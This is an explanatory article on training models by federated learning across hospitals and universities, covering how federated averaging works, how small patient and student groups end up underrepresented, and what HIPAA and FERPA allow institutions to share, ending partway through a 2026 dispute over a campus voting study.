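# Federated learning across hospitals and schools: HIPAA, FERPA and the groups missing from training data

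## Why records stay apart and how federated learning works

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on the records of several institutions without moving the records. A central server sends the same model to every institution. Each institution trains the model on its own records and sends back the updated parameters, which the server merges into one model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from the text and photos on people's phones. Hospitals have since adopted the method. Privacy law limits how both hospitals and universities share records, and a single institution may hold too few records of some groups to train a model that works for those groups.

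### Two institutions with too few records

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 patient records, and its staff want a model that predicts which emergency patients will return within a month. Last year 1,000 patients did. Native American patients account for 120 of the records and 12 of the returns, so the model has only 12 examples of returns from that group to learn from. A university in the same city wants to identify first-year students who are likely to drop out. Of its 4,000 student records, 30 are from students who grew up in foster care, nine of whom dropped out. Other hospitals and universities hold records of more people in these groups, but each collection is a silo, meaning that only the institution holding it can use it.

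Federal privacy law is part of the reason hospitals and schools keep their records apart. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers health plans, clearinghouses and providers that handle claims electronically. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), its Privacy Rule limits how they may use or disclose identifiable health information without the patient's authorization. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) forbids schools and universities that receive Department of Education funding to disclose identifiable information from a student's records without written consent, unless an exception applies.

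HIPAA covers protected health information (PHI), and FERPA covers education records. The *Joint Guidance on the Application of the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act* (U.S. Department of Health and Human Services and U.S. Department of Education, 2019) defines an education record as one that is directly related to a student and maintained by a school or someone acting for it. Education records include more than grades. *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (Cole, 2021) lists test scores, disciplinary accounts and mental health records among the files that schools keep. HIPAA's definition of PHI excludes records covered by FERPA, so a vaccination record in a public school nurse's cabinet is normally an education record, while the same entry in a pediatrician's system is PHI. Both laws also allow some sharing without consent, but in different ways.

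Central pooling, which means copying the records of several institutions into one place, faces obstacles besides law. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, describe most industries' data as "isolated islands" and blame competition and complicated administrative procedures as well as privacy. They add that even departments of the same company resist merging their data. McWeeney (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, says that perceived risk and a limited grasp of the alternatives produce "over-restrictive" local policies at academic medical centers, the hospitals attached to medical schools. McWeeney's co-authors include staff of NVIDIA, which makes software for federated learning. Neither work measures how often the obstacle is law and how often it is habit or rivalry. Still, the records may be no easier to get after a project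 solves the legal problem.

### Training a model and scoring it

A predictive model is a formula that turns a record into a score, and its parameters are the numbers in the formula that training adjusts. In a simple model for the hospital, one parameter, *w*, might multiply the number of emergency visits a patient made in the past year. The larger *w* is, the more each visit raises the predicted risk. Training starts from some value of *w*, compares the predictions with what happened to the patients, and computes the gradient, which is how fast the average error would change if *w* grew slightly. It then changes *w* slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Real models have far more parameters. Two of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 199,210 and 1,663,370, and training adjusts every one in this way.

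Training lowers the average error over all 10,000 records, and the 120 Native American patients contribute 1.2 percent of those records. If earlier visits mean something different for them, training will choose a *w* that mostly suits the other patients.

Medical work often uses two measures of performance. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model scores five patients. The two who came back got 0.9 and 0.4, and the three who did not got 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who came back with one who did not, and the patient who came back has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If nurses telephone everyone above 0.45, they reach one of the two patients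 who will come back, a sensitivity of 50 percent, and make one needless call. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises sensitivity to 100 percent without adding needless calls. The AUC stays the same because it depends only on the ranking.

Either measure can be good overall but poor for a small group. Say the hospital's model flags 900 of the 988 returning patients who are not Native American and 3 of the 12 who are. Sensitivity is then 90.3 percent overall but 25 percent for Native American patients. A subgroup test, which measures performance separately for each group, would reveal this gap, although with 12 cases a single patient shifts the result by about 8 percentage points.

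The representation gap is the difference between a group's share of the training data and its share of the people the model will serve. If the hospital passes its model to a regional network where 6 percent of patients are Native American, the gap is 4.8 percentage points. If the model serves only the hospital's own patients and their makeup stays the same, the gap is zero, but there are still only 12 returns to learn from. A joint project can fix a low share without fixing a low count, or the reverse.

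### One round, step by step

In federated learning each institution taking part is a site, and the model they share is the global model. Training goes in rounds, which AEPD and EDPS (2025), the Spanish data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor, set out in much this order:

1. The server sends every site the current global model. In the first round this is an untrained or pre-trained starting model.
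2. Each site trains its copy on its own records, usually for a fixed number of passes through them.
3. Each site returns a model update, meaning the changed parameters or the gradients.
4. The server combines the updates into a new global model.
5. The server sends the new model out and the next round begins, until the project reaches a set number of rounds or a target performance.

No record leaves its site at any step, though the updates can themselves leak information about the records behind them.

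The standard way to do step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced along with the method's name. It takes a weighted mean, and a site's weight is its share of all the records:

$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

Here *K* is the number of sites, *n_k* is the number of records at site *k*, *N* is the total number of records across sites, and *w_k* is the value that site *k* reached by training locally. A model with a million parameters requires a million of these sums, one for each parameter.

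Suppose three hospitals train the one-parameter model above, where *w* is the weight on earlier emergency visits.

| Hospital | Records | Share of records | Value returned | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.320 |
| B | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| C | 500 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.060 |
| Global model | 10,000 | 1.00 | | 0.470 |

The new global value is 0.47. If the round began at 0.50, the hospitals could instead send their changes from that value, which are −0.10, +0.10 and +0.70. Their weighted mean is −0.03, which also gives 0.47. The effect of earlier visits estimated from Hospital C's records was three times as strong as the one from Hospital A's, but Hospital C receives a global value close to Hospital A's.

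There is a good reason to weight by records all the same. Write *F_k(w)* for the average error at site *k*. The average error over everybody's records is then the same weighted sum, *F(w) = Σ (n_k/N) F_k(w)*. If each site takes exactly one training step of size *η* from the shared starting value *w₀*, using all its records, it arrives at *w_k = w₀ − η∇F_k(w₀)*, where ∇ stands for the gradient. Averaging those results gives

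$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k = w_0 - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, \nabla F_k(w_0) = w_0 - \eta \nabla F(w_0)$$

which is the very step that central pooling would have taken. So with one step per round, federation and pooling are the same calculation, carried out in different places.

In practice sites take many steps per round, because sending the model back and forth after each one is slow. On a standard set of small photographs, McMahan and colleagues reached 85 percent accuracy in 2,000 rounds of FedAvg. Ordinary training needed 99,000 steps to reach the same accuracy, and in a federation each step would have required a round of communication. With many steps per round, the result no longer exactly matches training on pooled records, because each site's model moves some way towards what suits its own records before the server averages.

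Averaging separately trained models does not always work. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognize digits, using a separate set of 600 images for each. When the models started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either original model. In each round of federated learning, the server sends every site the same model, so all sites start training from the same parameters.

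The number of training rounds also depends on how similar the sites' data are. One version of FedAvg reached 99 percent accuracy at reading digits in 20 rounds when the images were shuffled evenly among 100 simulated phones, but needed 229 when most phones held only two of the ten digits. A less extreme, more natural split had the opposite effect. A model learning to predict Shakespeare's text reached its target in 41 rounds when each simulated phone held one character's lines, compared with 192 when the lines were evenly mixed. The researchers suspect that a few characters with very long parts made local training more useful. Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and coding habits, so neither experiment shows how many rounds a given network will need.

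### Same fields or same people

Everything so far assumes horizontal federation, in which the sites hold records on different people but record the same things about them. If each site's records are a table, horizontal federation adds rows. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two regional banks that have few customers in common but keep the same kind of data on each. A medical example is the MRI scans from several hospitals in *Federated knee injury diagnosis using few shot learning*.

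In vertical federation, the sites hold different columns of data about the same people. For example, a hospital may have a patient's diagnoses while a genomics laboratory has the same patient's DNA results. A university and its city's hospital could use this approach to predict dropout from grades and medical history, but their project would have to satisfy both FERPA and HIPAA.

FedAvg does not work in the vertical case, because the sites' parameters belong to different fields and cannot be averaged. The sites must first match the records that belong to the same person. They then compute the error and its gradients jointly, under encryption or a similar protection. Yang and colleagues note that each site ends up with only the parameters for its own fields, so the sites must cooperate on every prediction. They also describe federated transfer learning, for sites that share few people and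 few fields.

The choice between the two affects which groups are missing from the training data. Horizontal federation can add people whom the first hospital never saw, whereas vertical federation adds no one new. In its basic form, vertical federation trains only on people who appear at every site, so a student who has never been to the hospital is left out. McWeeney expects horizontal federation to be more common for academic medical centers, and from here on "federated learning" refers to that kind unless otherwise noted.

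### From phones to hospitals

McMahan and colleagues designed the method for phones. They assumed a very large number of devices that each held little data and were often offline or on slow connections, so the server selected only a random fraction of them to train in each round. Hospital networks have few sites, each with many records and a steady connection. AEPD and EDPS call the phone version "cross-device" and the organizational version "cross-silo".

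Sheller, Reina and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data*, brought federated learning to medical imaging. They took brain scans that ten institutions had already contributed to a public collection, divided them by institution again, and trained a model to outline tumors as if each institution had kept its own scans. They evaluated it with the Dice coefficient, which scores the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's from 0 to 1. If each marks 100 pixels and 85 coincide, Dice is 0.85, which is about how well expert neuroradiologists agree with one another on this task. The federated model scored 0.852, and a model trained on the pooled scans scored 0.862.

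Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) then ran a larger test, described in *Federated learning in medicine*, and also tried the models on patients from two hospitals outside the group. The ten sites in the group had 88, 22, 34, 12, 8, 4, 8, 14, 15 and 5 patients, so under FedAvg the largest had 42 percent of the weight and the smallest 2 percent. All ten took part in every round. The table gives mean Dice scores.

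| Training data | Held-out patients of the ten sites | Washington University | MD Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site alone (average of ten) | 0.733 | 0.666 | 0.705 |
| Largest site alone (88 patients) | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.773 |
| Ten sites, federated | 0.857 | 0.771 | 0.820 |
| Ten sites, pooled | 0.862 | 0.782 | 0.828 |

Keeping the records apart lowered performance by about 0.01 or less in every column, though federated training needed 2.26 times as many passes through the data. A typical site gained much more than that by joining the federation. The largest site gained less, which may matter when persuading it to join. Sites with more patients did not always train better models on their own. Of the ten sites, the one with 22 patients produced the worst model when it trained alone, behind the site with four.

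Yang and colleagues define this comparison formally. If *V_FED* is the performance of the federated model and *V_SUM* that of the pooled one, the method has "δ-accuracy loss" when |*V_FED* − *V_SUM*| < δ. On the ten sites' own held-out patients, the 2020 result meets this definition for any δ above 0.005. But *V* is a single score for a whole test set, so a federated model could match the pooled one overall and do much worse for a group that makes up 1 percent of patients. The scores above cannot rule this out, because they sort patients by hospital and not by race, sex or age. Matching the pooled model is also a modest standard. That model's score dropped from 0.862 on the ten sites' patients to 0.782 at Washington University, and a federated model that matches it would share its weakness on kinds of patients or scanners missing from all the sites.

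### Three claims to test

The case for federated learning in health care usually combines three claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false. Topaloglu, Morrell and colleagues (2021) make all three within a few sentences in *In the Pursuit of Privacy*. They say that patient protection laws make it cumbersome to train models across institutions, that health datasets underrepresent minorities and models do worse for them, and that federated learning may help by reaching those groups' data in many places.

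Privacy law keeps records apart only if HIPAA or FERPA forbids sharing them. If these laws permit a project but the records still are not shared, the cause lies in contracts, rivalry or local policy, and a technique designed to satisfy privacy law may be the wrong remedy.

It is hard to show that keeping records separate leaves groups out of training data. There is evidence that models perform worse outside the places where they were built. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of medical AI in clinical use. The AI was right 82.9 percent of the time in the country or city where it was developed, compared with 77.3 percent for clinicians. Elsewhere, the AI was right 74.1 percent of the time and clinicians 76.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But these figures compare places rather than groups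 of patients, and the reviewers inferred race from the patients' country when a study did not report it. Often nobody can check whether a group is missing. According to *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025), 31 of 70 US studies of clinical AI did not report ethnicity for their training data. A group may also be missing for reasons unrelated to separate records, for instance because its members seldom get to a hospital.

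Whether federation repairs the gap depends on who joins and how the server combines their updates. If the invented hospital federates with nine others just like it, the number of Native American returns rises from 12 to 120, but the group's share of the data stays at 1.2 percent. A partner that treats many Native American patients would raise both. But if that partner is small, FedAvg may give its update little weight, as happened with Hospital C, whose own records supported a value of 1.20 but which got back 0.47. Only a subgroup test on enough of the missing group's own patients or students can show whether the global model is any better for that group.

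## What HIPAA lets a hospital share

HIPAA gives a hospital four main ways to share patient records for research. The hospital can get each patient's permission, have a review board waive that requirement, remove the most direct identifiers and sign a contract with the recipient, or remove enough identifying information that the records no longer count as protected health information (PHI). HHS defines research as a systematic investigation meant to produce "generalizable knowledge", which would cover most models that several hospitals build together and publish.

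| Route | Regulation | What the recipient may get | What the hospital needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | 45 CFR 164.508 | Whatever the patient agreed to | A signed form from each patient |
| Waiver | 45 CFR 164.512(i) | The PHI that a review board finds necessary | The board's documented approval |
| Limited data set | 45 CFR 164.514(e) | Records with full dates and ZIP codes but no names or other direct identifiers | A data use agreement |
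| De-identification | 45 CFR 164.514(b) | Records that are no longer PHI | Removal of 18 identifiers, or an expert's written finding |

### Asking patients

An authorization is a patient's signed permission to use or disclose their records. An authorization for research does not have to expire, and HHS allows it to cover future studies if the form describes them well enough that patients would expect their records to be used in them. Once patients sign, the hospital can share whatever the form covers. But many patients do not sign, and those who do may differ from the rest.

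A heart disease registry at the University of Michigan lost most of its participants after the HIPAA Privacy Rule took effect, according to *Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, a 2009 review from National Academies Press. Before the rule, staff asked patients by telephone to consent to a follow-up survey, and 96 percent agreed. Afterwards the registry needed written consent and an authorization, and 34 percent agreed. Those who agreed were more likely to be older, married and white, and less likely to die within six months.

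The switch from telephone to paper may explain part of that fall, but two randomized experiments isolated the effect of the authorization form. At the Mayo Clinic, 55 percent of people took part when there was no form, and fewer than 40 percent did when there was one. The researchers found no detectable bias in who took part, perhaps because their form was only one page. At Emory University, adding an authorization form cut the share of African American patients willing to join a blood pressure drug trial from 39 to 27 percent.

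If 34 percent of patients at the hypothetical hospital with 10,000 records signed authorizations, its 12 records from Native American patients would shrink to about four, even if that group signed as often as everyone else. Authorization suits a clinical trial, where staff meet every participant, but it can worsen the shortage in a project that already has too few records from small groups.

### A waiver from a review board

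A hospital can share PHI without authorization if an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people, or a similar privacy board approves a waiver. Section 164.512(i), as the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations) gives it, requires the board to find that:

- the project poses no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy, with plans to protect the identifiers, destroy them as early as possible and prevent reuse
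- the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver
- they could not practicably do it without PHI.

A study of thousands of old records can often meet these tests. A waiver also keeps every patient in the data, so it avoids the skew that authorization can cause.

The main difficulty is the time approval takes, which grows with the number of hospitals. HIPAA lets all of them rely on one board's waiver, and HHS's *Research Uses and Disclosures* confirms that a hospital may reasonably accept a researcher's documentation of it. But many hospitals insist on their own review. The National Academies Press review describes a University of Washington team that asked 19 hospitals to accept its board's approval for a study of birth records. None did, and all 19 had different forms and procedures. Another team sent one low-risk protocol on children injured in car crashes to 27 hospitals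 in Los Angeles County. Six refused to take part, and approval at the other 21 took a median of 118 days. Before the Privacy Rule, all 27 had approved a riskier trial of emergency airway treatment in children. The researchers blamed the rule for the difference but could not prove it.

Section 164.512(i) also lets researchers look through records to prepare a study before they have a waiver, as long as they take no PHI away. HHS allows them to do this remotely with suitable safeguards. Before choosing its partners, a project can therefore estimate how many patients from a missing group each hospital has treated.

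### Limited data sets

A limited data set is PHI without 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, street addresses, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* lists them all. The records can keep the patient's town, state, ZIP code and full dates of birth and treatment. A hospital can share a limited data set without patient authorization or a waiver, but only for research, public health or health care operations.

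The recipient must sign a data use agreement that states who may use the data and for what purposes. In it, the recipient promises to protect the data, report any misuse, hold subcontractors to the same terms, and not identify or contact the people in the data.

A limited data set suits the readmission model well because it can include race, ethnicity and admission dates, which show who returned within a month. The main difficulty is negotiating the data use agreements. The Institute of Medicine's *Beyond the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2009) reported "pervasive confusion" about their conditions. At some institutions, the burden of setting up an agreement stopped the research, while others signed routinely and gave patients little real protection. The Institute, which advises the government on health, wanted HHS to encourage limited data sets and explain the agreements better.

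### De-identified records

Once a hospital de-identifies records to HIPAA's standard, they are no longer PHI, and HIPAA does not limit who may receive them. Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not actually know that anyone could still identify a patient from what is left. The list includes the 16 kinds that a limited data set leaves out, along with two major additions:

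- **Places smaller than a state.** The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Otherwise it must change them to 000.
- **Dates more precise than a year.** It must also put everyone aged 90 or over in one category.

It must remove any other unique number, characteristic or code as well.

Researchers at the Albany College of Pharmacy measured how much information is lost when a limited data set is converted to Safe Harbor form. They used a data set covering 4,738 hospital discharges. The National Academies Press review reports that the number of unique data elements fell by 31 percent, from 810,456 to 562,171. The losses included the time between episodes of care. With only the year of each visit, nobody can tell whether a patient came back within a month, so a hospital would have to record that outcome before removing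 the dates.

Safe Harbor lets a hospital keep race, ethnicity and sex in its data, so researchers can still test a model on subgroups defined by any of these. But without counties, towns or full ZIP codes, they cannot compare Native American patients on a reservation with those in a nearby city, or match patients to the poverty rate of their neighborhood. They also cannot check whether a model works worse for patients aged 97 than for those aged 91.

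The other method, Expert Determination, can preserve more detail. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine and document that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* sets no numerical limit and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree. It reports that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04 percent. The expert may delete, blur or alter values, and HHS notes that it can take several rounds to agree on a result. *More Data Please!*, a 2020 Davis Wright Tremaine article by Adam Greene, a lawyer and former HHS regulator, says these experts are expensive and in short supply.

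Small groups are likely to lose the most detail because their members are easier to identify. One common safeguard, *k*-anonymity, requires every released combination of traits to fit at least *k* people. Suppose an expert sets *k* at 10 and the hypothetical hospital wants to release race, sex and age in 15 bands. Its 120 Native American patients fall into 30 combinations of sex and age, an average of four in each, while the other 9,880 patients average 329 per combination. The expert would have to merge or delete most of the Native American categories but could leave nearly all the others alone. Population figures may show enough similar people outside the hospital to permit more detail, but before work begins, a project should ask how the expert plans to handle small groups.

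### Vendors, quality improvement and the minimum necessary

A hospital can also give PHI to a business associate, a company that handles it on the hospital's behalf under a contract. The same company may serve several hospitals and combine their records, which HIPAA calls data aggregation. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned in June 2026 that data aggregation covers only analysis related to the health care operations of the hospitals that supplied the records, and does not entitle the company to train its own products.

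A hospital can use patient data for health care operations, which include improving the quality of care, without authorization or a waiver. A hospital that builds a readmission model mainly to help its own patients could therefore avoid the research rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, those rules apply when the primary purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge. A project usually counts as research if the hospital plans to publish a paper on it, while a model that a company intends to sell is harder to classify. If a quality project later becomes research, the hospital should document the change and start following the research rules.

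For any of these purposes, the hospital must generally limit PHI to the minimum necessary. Under the eCFR text, it may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. Developers often want as many fields as they can get, so Greene advises them to write down why they need each one. Developers who plan subgroup tests should include race, ethnicity, preferred language and location in that justification, or a hospital may leave them out as unnecessary.

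### How far HIPAA has slowed research

Researchers have used these routes to build large central pools of health records, but many researchers say that HIPAA has made their work harder. Ness (2007), in *Influence of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, surveyed 1,527 epidemiologists who had submitted a study to an IRB since the rule took effect. On a five-point scale of how much harder the rule had made research, 68 percent chose one of the top two scores. About a quarter thought it had greatly improved patients' confidentiality. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that 11 percent had thought of a study but never submitted it because they expected the IRB to reject it under HIPAA.

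Nobody can calculate the survey's response rate, because the professional societies emailed 10,347 addresses and many epidemiologists belonged to more than one society. Epidemiologists with bad experiences may also have been more likely to answer.

Ness also described five imaginary studies that HIPAA would have allowed without patient authorization, in some cases with a waiver. Depending on the study, between 5 and 34 percent of respondents expected their own board to reject it. Respondents were guessing what their boards would do, but their answers suggest that caution blocks some research that the law permits.

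California law required hospitals to report cancer cases to a registry, and HIPAA did not change that. The National Academies Press review says that 17 hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area restricted the registry's access anyway. The two-year dispute nearly ended a study of why African Americans in the area had a higher risk of lung cancer.

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2009 that the Privacy Rule, "as currently implemented", impeded important research and did not protect privacy well enough. It recommended creating a new system to oversee all health research and then having HHS exempt research from the rule. Rothstein objected in *Improve Privacy in Research by Eliminating Informed Consent?* (2009) that the Institute's report "misses the mark". HHS has not made the exemption, and the rule's research provisions still apply. HHS did make one change the Institute had requested when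 it confirmed that patients can authorize the use of their health information in future research.

Compliance also takes money and staff time. The Michigan registry spent an extra $8,704.50 in the first year and $4,558.50 in each later year. In a survey of researchers at 15 health system research centers, respondents reported a median of 20 additional staff hours, and 12 percent reported 100 or more. Large hospitals can meet these demands more easily than small clinics. When a federal agency interviewed 33 researchers and compliance officials in 2004, 42 percent said that many small providers and others serving disadvantaged patients had stayed out of research because they could not meet all the requirements. This testimony directly links the burden of privacy law to groups missing from research data, but it comes from only 33 people and is more than 20 years old.

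The role of competition is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues named it as one cause of isolated data, but the surveys covered HIPAA, so they cannot show how often a hospital cited the law when it really wanted to keep its data from a rival. When a hospital declines to share, a project's organizers can ask which of the four routes it considered and why each one failed. If the hospital has no legal objection to a limited data set, for example, the obstacle is probably something other than the law.

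### Training at each hospital needs a legal basis

HIPAA restricts how a hospital uses protected health information (PHI) internally as well as how it discloses PHI to others, so each site in a federation needs a legal basis for local training.

Greene treats training as a use of PHI, and a careful hospital would do the same. Davis Wright Tremaine points to a possible argument against this view. In a 2000 comment, HHS said that "use" covered what people do with the product of computer processing, not the internal processing itself. On that reading, an algorithm could learn from millions of records without using them, provided no person saw them. Greene doubts that a project should rely on this, because the comment does not have the force of law and HHS later said that ransomware that encrypts PHI causes a disclosure, even if no one reads the records. A regulator could also distinguish training,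 which learns from every record, from a search, which merely passes over most of them.

If ten hospitals train a model for research, each needs authorizations, a waiver, a limited data set or de-identified records. They can share one waiver if they are willing to trust one board, but judging by past multi-hospital studies, many probably won't be. Federation makes one of the waiver tests easier to meet, because a board may see less risk to privacy when identifiable records never leave the hospital.

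Some projects have no HIPAA-related reason to federate. McWeeney describes several academic medical centers that train a fairly simple model on de-identified clinical data, and rates the project as low risk. HIPAA would also allow those centers to copy the same records into one place. They might still prefer federation because of contracts, local policy or a wish to keep control.

### Is a model update PHI?

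A model can sometimes memorize details of the records it was trained on. Topaloglu and colleagues therefore argue that a model in a federation should count as PHI, even when it is only partly trained. The model would then fall under HIPAA's Security Rule, which governs how hospitals and their business associates protect electronic PHI. The researchers believe this would make it harder for an attacker to reach whatever the model had memorized.

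The opposite reading starts from HIPAA's definition of PHI, which covers health information only if it identifies someone or there is a reasonable basis to believe that it could. HHS gives the example of a health plan that reports its members' average age as 45. That figure is calculated from individual records, but it is not PHI because it identifies nobody. A model update is also calculated from many records and has no field for a name or an address. HHS adds that a hospital does not have "actual knowledge" of a risk under Safe Harbor merely because it knows of studies in which researchers re-identified people.

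An update is more like an average age when the model has few parameters and the hospital has many patients. An average reduces thousands of records to a single number, and a model with ten parameters trained on 8,000 patients is fairly close to that HHS example. But if a hospital with only four patients, like the smallest site in the brain tumor test, trained a network of 1.7 million parameters, its update would contain more than 400,000 numbers per patient. That does not prove that anyone could recover a scan from the update, but it is hardly a summary in the ordinary sense. The definition depends on whether identification is reasonably possible, so an update's status under HIPAA should depend on the model, the number of records and who receives the update.

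HHS does not appear to have settled how de-identification applies to model updates. Its de-identification guidance discusses tables and written notes but not trained models, and the 2026 guide by Morgan Lewis cites no ruling on model updates. The guide warns that synthetic records are not automatically de-identified, because the process that generates them could reveal information about real people, and the same caution makes sense for model updates.

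The regulations have not resolved it either. The eCFR text of section 164.514, current to July 2026, shows no amendment since 2013, and section 164.512 shows none since April 2024. HHS has proposed changes to the Security Rule that could affect any network that treats its model updates as PHI.

Until HHS rules on whether model updates are PHI, a project can plan as if they were. In a research project, the waiver or data use agreement should cover sending updates as well as local training, and it should name the server's operator and the other sites as recipients. In a quality improvement project, a company that runs the server should have a business associate agreement with every hospital. Training on a limited data set adds protection, since the data exclude names and medical record numbers and the recipients have promised not to identify anyone. Alternatively, an expert could assess whether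 the updates meet the "very small" risk standard, though this would add cost and delay.

### Rules that apply beside HIPAA

Genomic data bring extra restrictions. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers does not mention DNA, yet a person's genetic sequence can match a named sample in another database. The Institute of Medicine asked HHS in 2009 to clarify when DNA counts as PHI. Researchers who obtain controlled genomic data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must also follow its terms of access. They should check whether those terms let them share or keep a model trained on the data, because every round of federated learning sends the model to other institutions. McWeeney also notes that NIH has barred researchers in certain "countries of concern" from its databases.

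A Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, limits the access that people and organizations linked to countries of concern have to large collections of sensitive personal data about Americans, including human genomic data. McWeeney warns that even in a federation, someone could recover such data from a large model that had memorized it. The restrictions apply to foreign companies and also to individuals who live in a country of concern or work for an organization there. A network should therefore check who can see the model and the updates, including contractors and remote staff, before it gives anyone access.

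State law can be stricter than HIPAA, and a separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, protects records from federally assisted treatment for substance use. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that many states have special rules for HIV, mental health or genetic information, some of which require consent where HIPAA does not. In a study of medication use from the 1990s, researchers needed individual consent under Minnesota law and got it from only 26 of 140 patients. In states where a general permission given at enrollment was enough, they included 93 percent. Hospitals in the same federation may therefore be able to contribute records from very different shares of their patients. Leaving out sensitive records may simplify the legal work, but it also removes people with those conditions from the training data.

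## What FERPA lets a school or university share

Under FERPA, a university must get each student's written consent to share identifiable student records unless the project fits one of the law's exceptions, none of which covers research in general. If the university removes the identifying information first, it doesn't need consent. FERPA has no equivalent of the waiver that lets a hospital use identifiable records for research without asking patients.

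### Records, identifiers and disclosures

FERPA's consent rule applies when a school discloses personally identifiable information from an education record. Section 99.3 of the regulations, which the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page reproduces, defines each of these terms. Its definition of an education record covers both current and former students.

Personally identifiable information includes names, addresses, student numbers and biometric records such as fingerprints and DNA sequences. It also includes indirect identifiers, such as date of birth, and anything else "linked or linkable" to a specific student. Information falls into this last category if a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, could use it to identify the student with reasonable certainty.

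Disclosure means giving any party access to this information, or passing it on by any means, unless that party provided or created the record. A "party" can be an individual, so a university also needs a legal basis for showing records to its own staff.

### Consent and school officials

A consent form must name the records, the purpose and the recipients, and the student must sign and date it, on paper or electronically. Parents sign for schoolchildren under 18. Consent works poorly for a dropout model because the project needs the records of students who have left and may be hard to reach. If only three of the hypothetical university's nine dropouts who had been in foster care returned the form, the model would have three examples from that group.

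Under section 99.31(a)(1), a university can share records without consent with school officials who have a "legitimate educational interest" in them, which generally means they need the records to do their jobs. The U.S. Department of Education's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) amended the regulations to also allow disclosures to contractors. A contractor must do work that the university would otherwise give to employees, and the university must directly control how the contractor uses and maintains the records. Cole notes that a contract can establish this control.

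A company could therefore build a dropout model for one university. A joint model is harder to justify. Cole explains that contractors may use records only for the function the school assigned them. A contractor that merged five universities' records would be using each university's records partly to benefit the other four. HIPAA expressly lets a business associate combine several hospitals' records for those hospitals' health care operations, but FERPA's regulations have no such provision for contractors.

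### The studies exception

Section 99.31(a)(6) lets schools disclose identifiable records to organizations that conduct certain studies. People often mistake it for a research exception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FERPA Exceptions* (2024), but FERPA does not have one. The study must be for, or on behalf of, the schools that supply the records, and it must aim to do one of three things:

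- develop, validate or administer predictive tests
- administer student aid programs
- improve instruction.

A historian studying how family income affected students' choice of major would probably not qualify under FERPA, no matter how secure the data was. HIPAA doesn't limit subject matter this way, so a review board can waive patient authorization for any health research that meets HIPAA's waiver criteria.

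The school and the organization must also sign an agreement that sets out the study's purpose, scope and duration and the information the school will disclose. The organization must use identifiable information only for that study and keep anyone outside its team from identifying students or parents. It must destroy the identifiable information by a stated time, once it is no longer needed for the study. The school may refuse any study, and it does not have to initiate one or endorse the results.

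These conditions do not rule out pooling records centrally. Cole gives the example of an organization that compares student outcomes across several school districts. Such an organization would need records from all of them.

### Testing a joint dropout model

Suppose five universities want to send identifiable records to a research institute to build one dropout model for all of them. Whether the studies exception covers this depends on how broadly one reads the exception.

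| Condition | Reading that lets the model through | Reading that keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| For or on behalf of the universities | Each university signs the agreement and plans to use the model | The institute wants a publication or a product, and the universities only supply data |
| Predictive tests | A model that turns a student's record into a risk score is a predictive test | A test is something students sit, such as a placement exam |
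| Student aid | The universities will use the scores to award emergency grants | The scores go to advisers who have no role in student aid |
| Improving instruction | Tutoring and redesigned courses count as instruction | Predicting who will leave does not change how anyone teaches |

The project must meet the condition in the first row and any one of the other three. "Predictive tests" looks like the best fit, since developing, validating and administering are roughly what a team does with a model. But the regulations do not define the phrase, and a cautious university lawyer could insist that it means exams. The universities would have a stronger case if they also committed to using the scores for tutoring or grants.

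A dispute that began in February 2026 shows the risk of reading FERPA broadly. The National Study of Learning, Voting, and Engagement, based at Tufts University, measures how many students vote at more than 1,000 colleges. The National Student Clearinghouse, which holds enrollment records for colleges, matched students to public voting records, added details such as race, sex and major, and removed the identifiers before sending the files to the researchers.

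Debevoise & Plimpton's *Recent Developments Relating to Voting Initiatives on Campuses* (2026) sets out the study's three arguments under FERPA:

- The matching used only directory information, meaning details such as name and major that a college may publish if it gives notice and lets students opt out.
- The studies exception covered any other identifiable information, probably because the reports could improve the teaching of civics.
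- The files that reached the researchers were de-identified.

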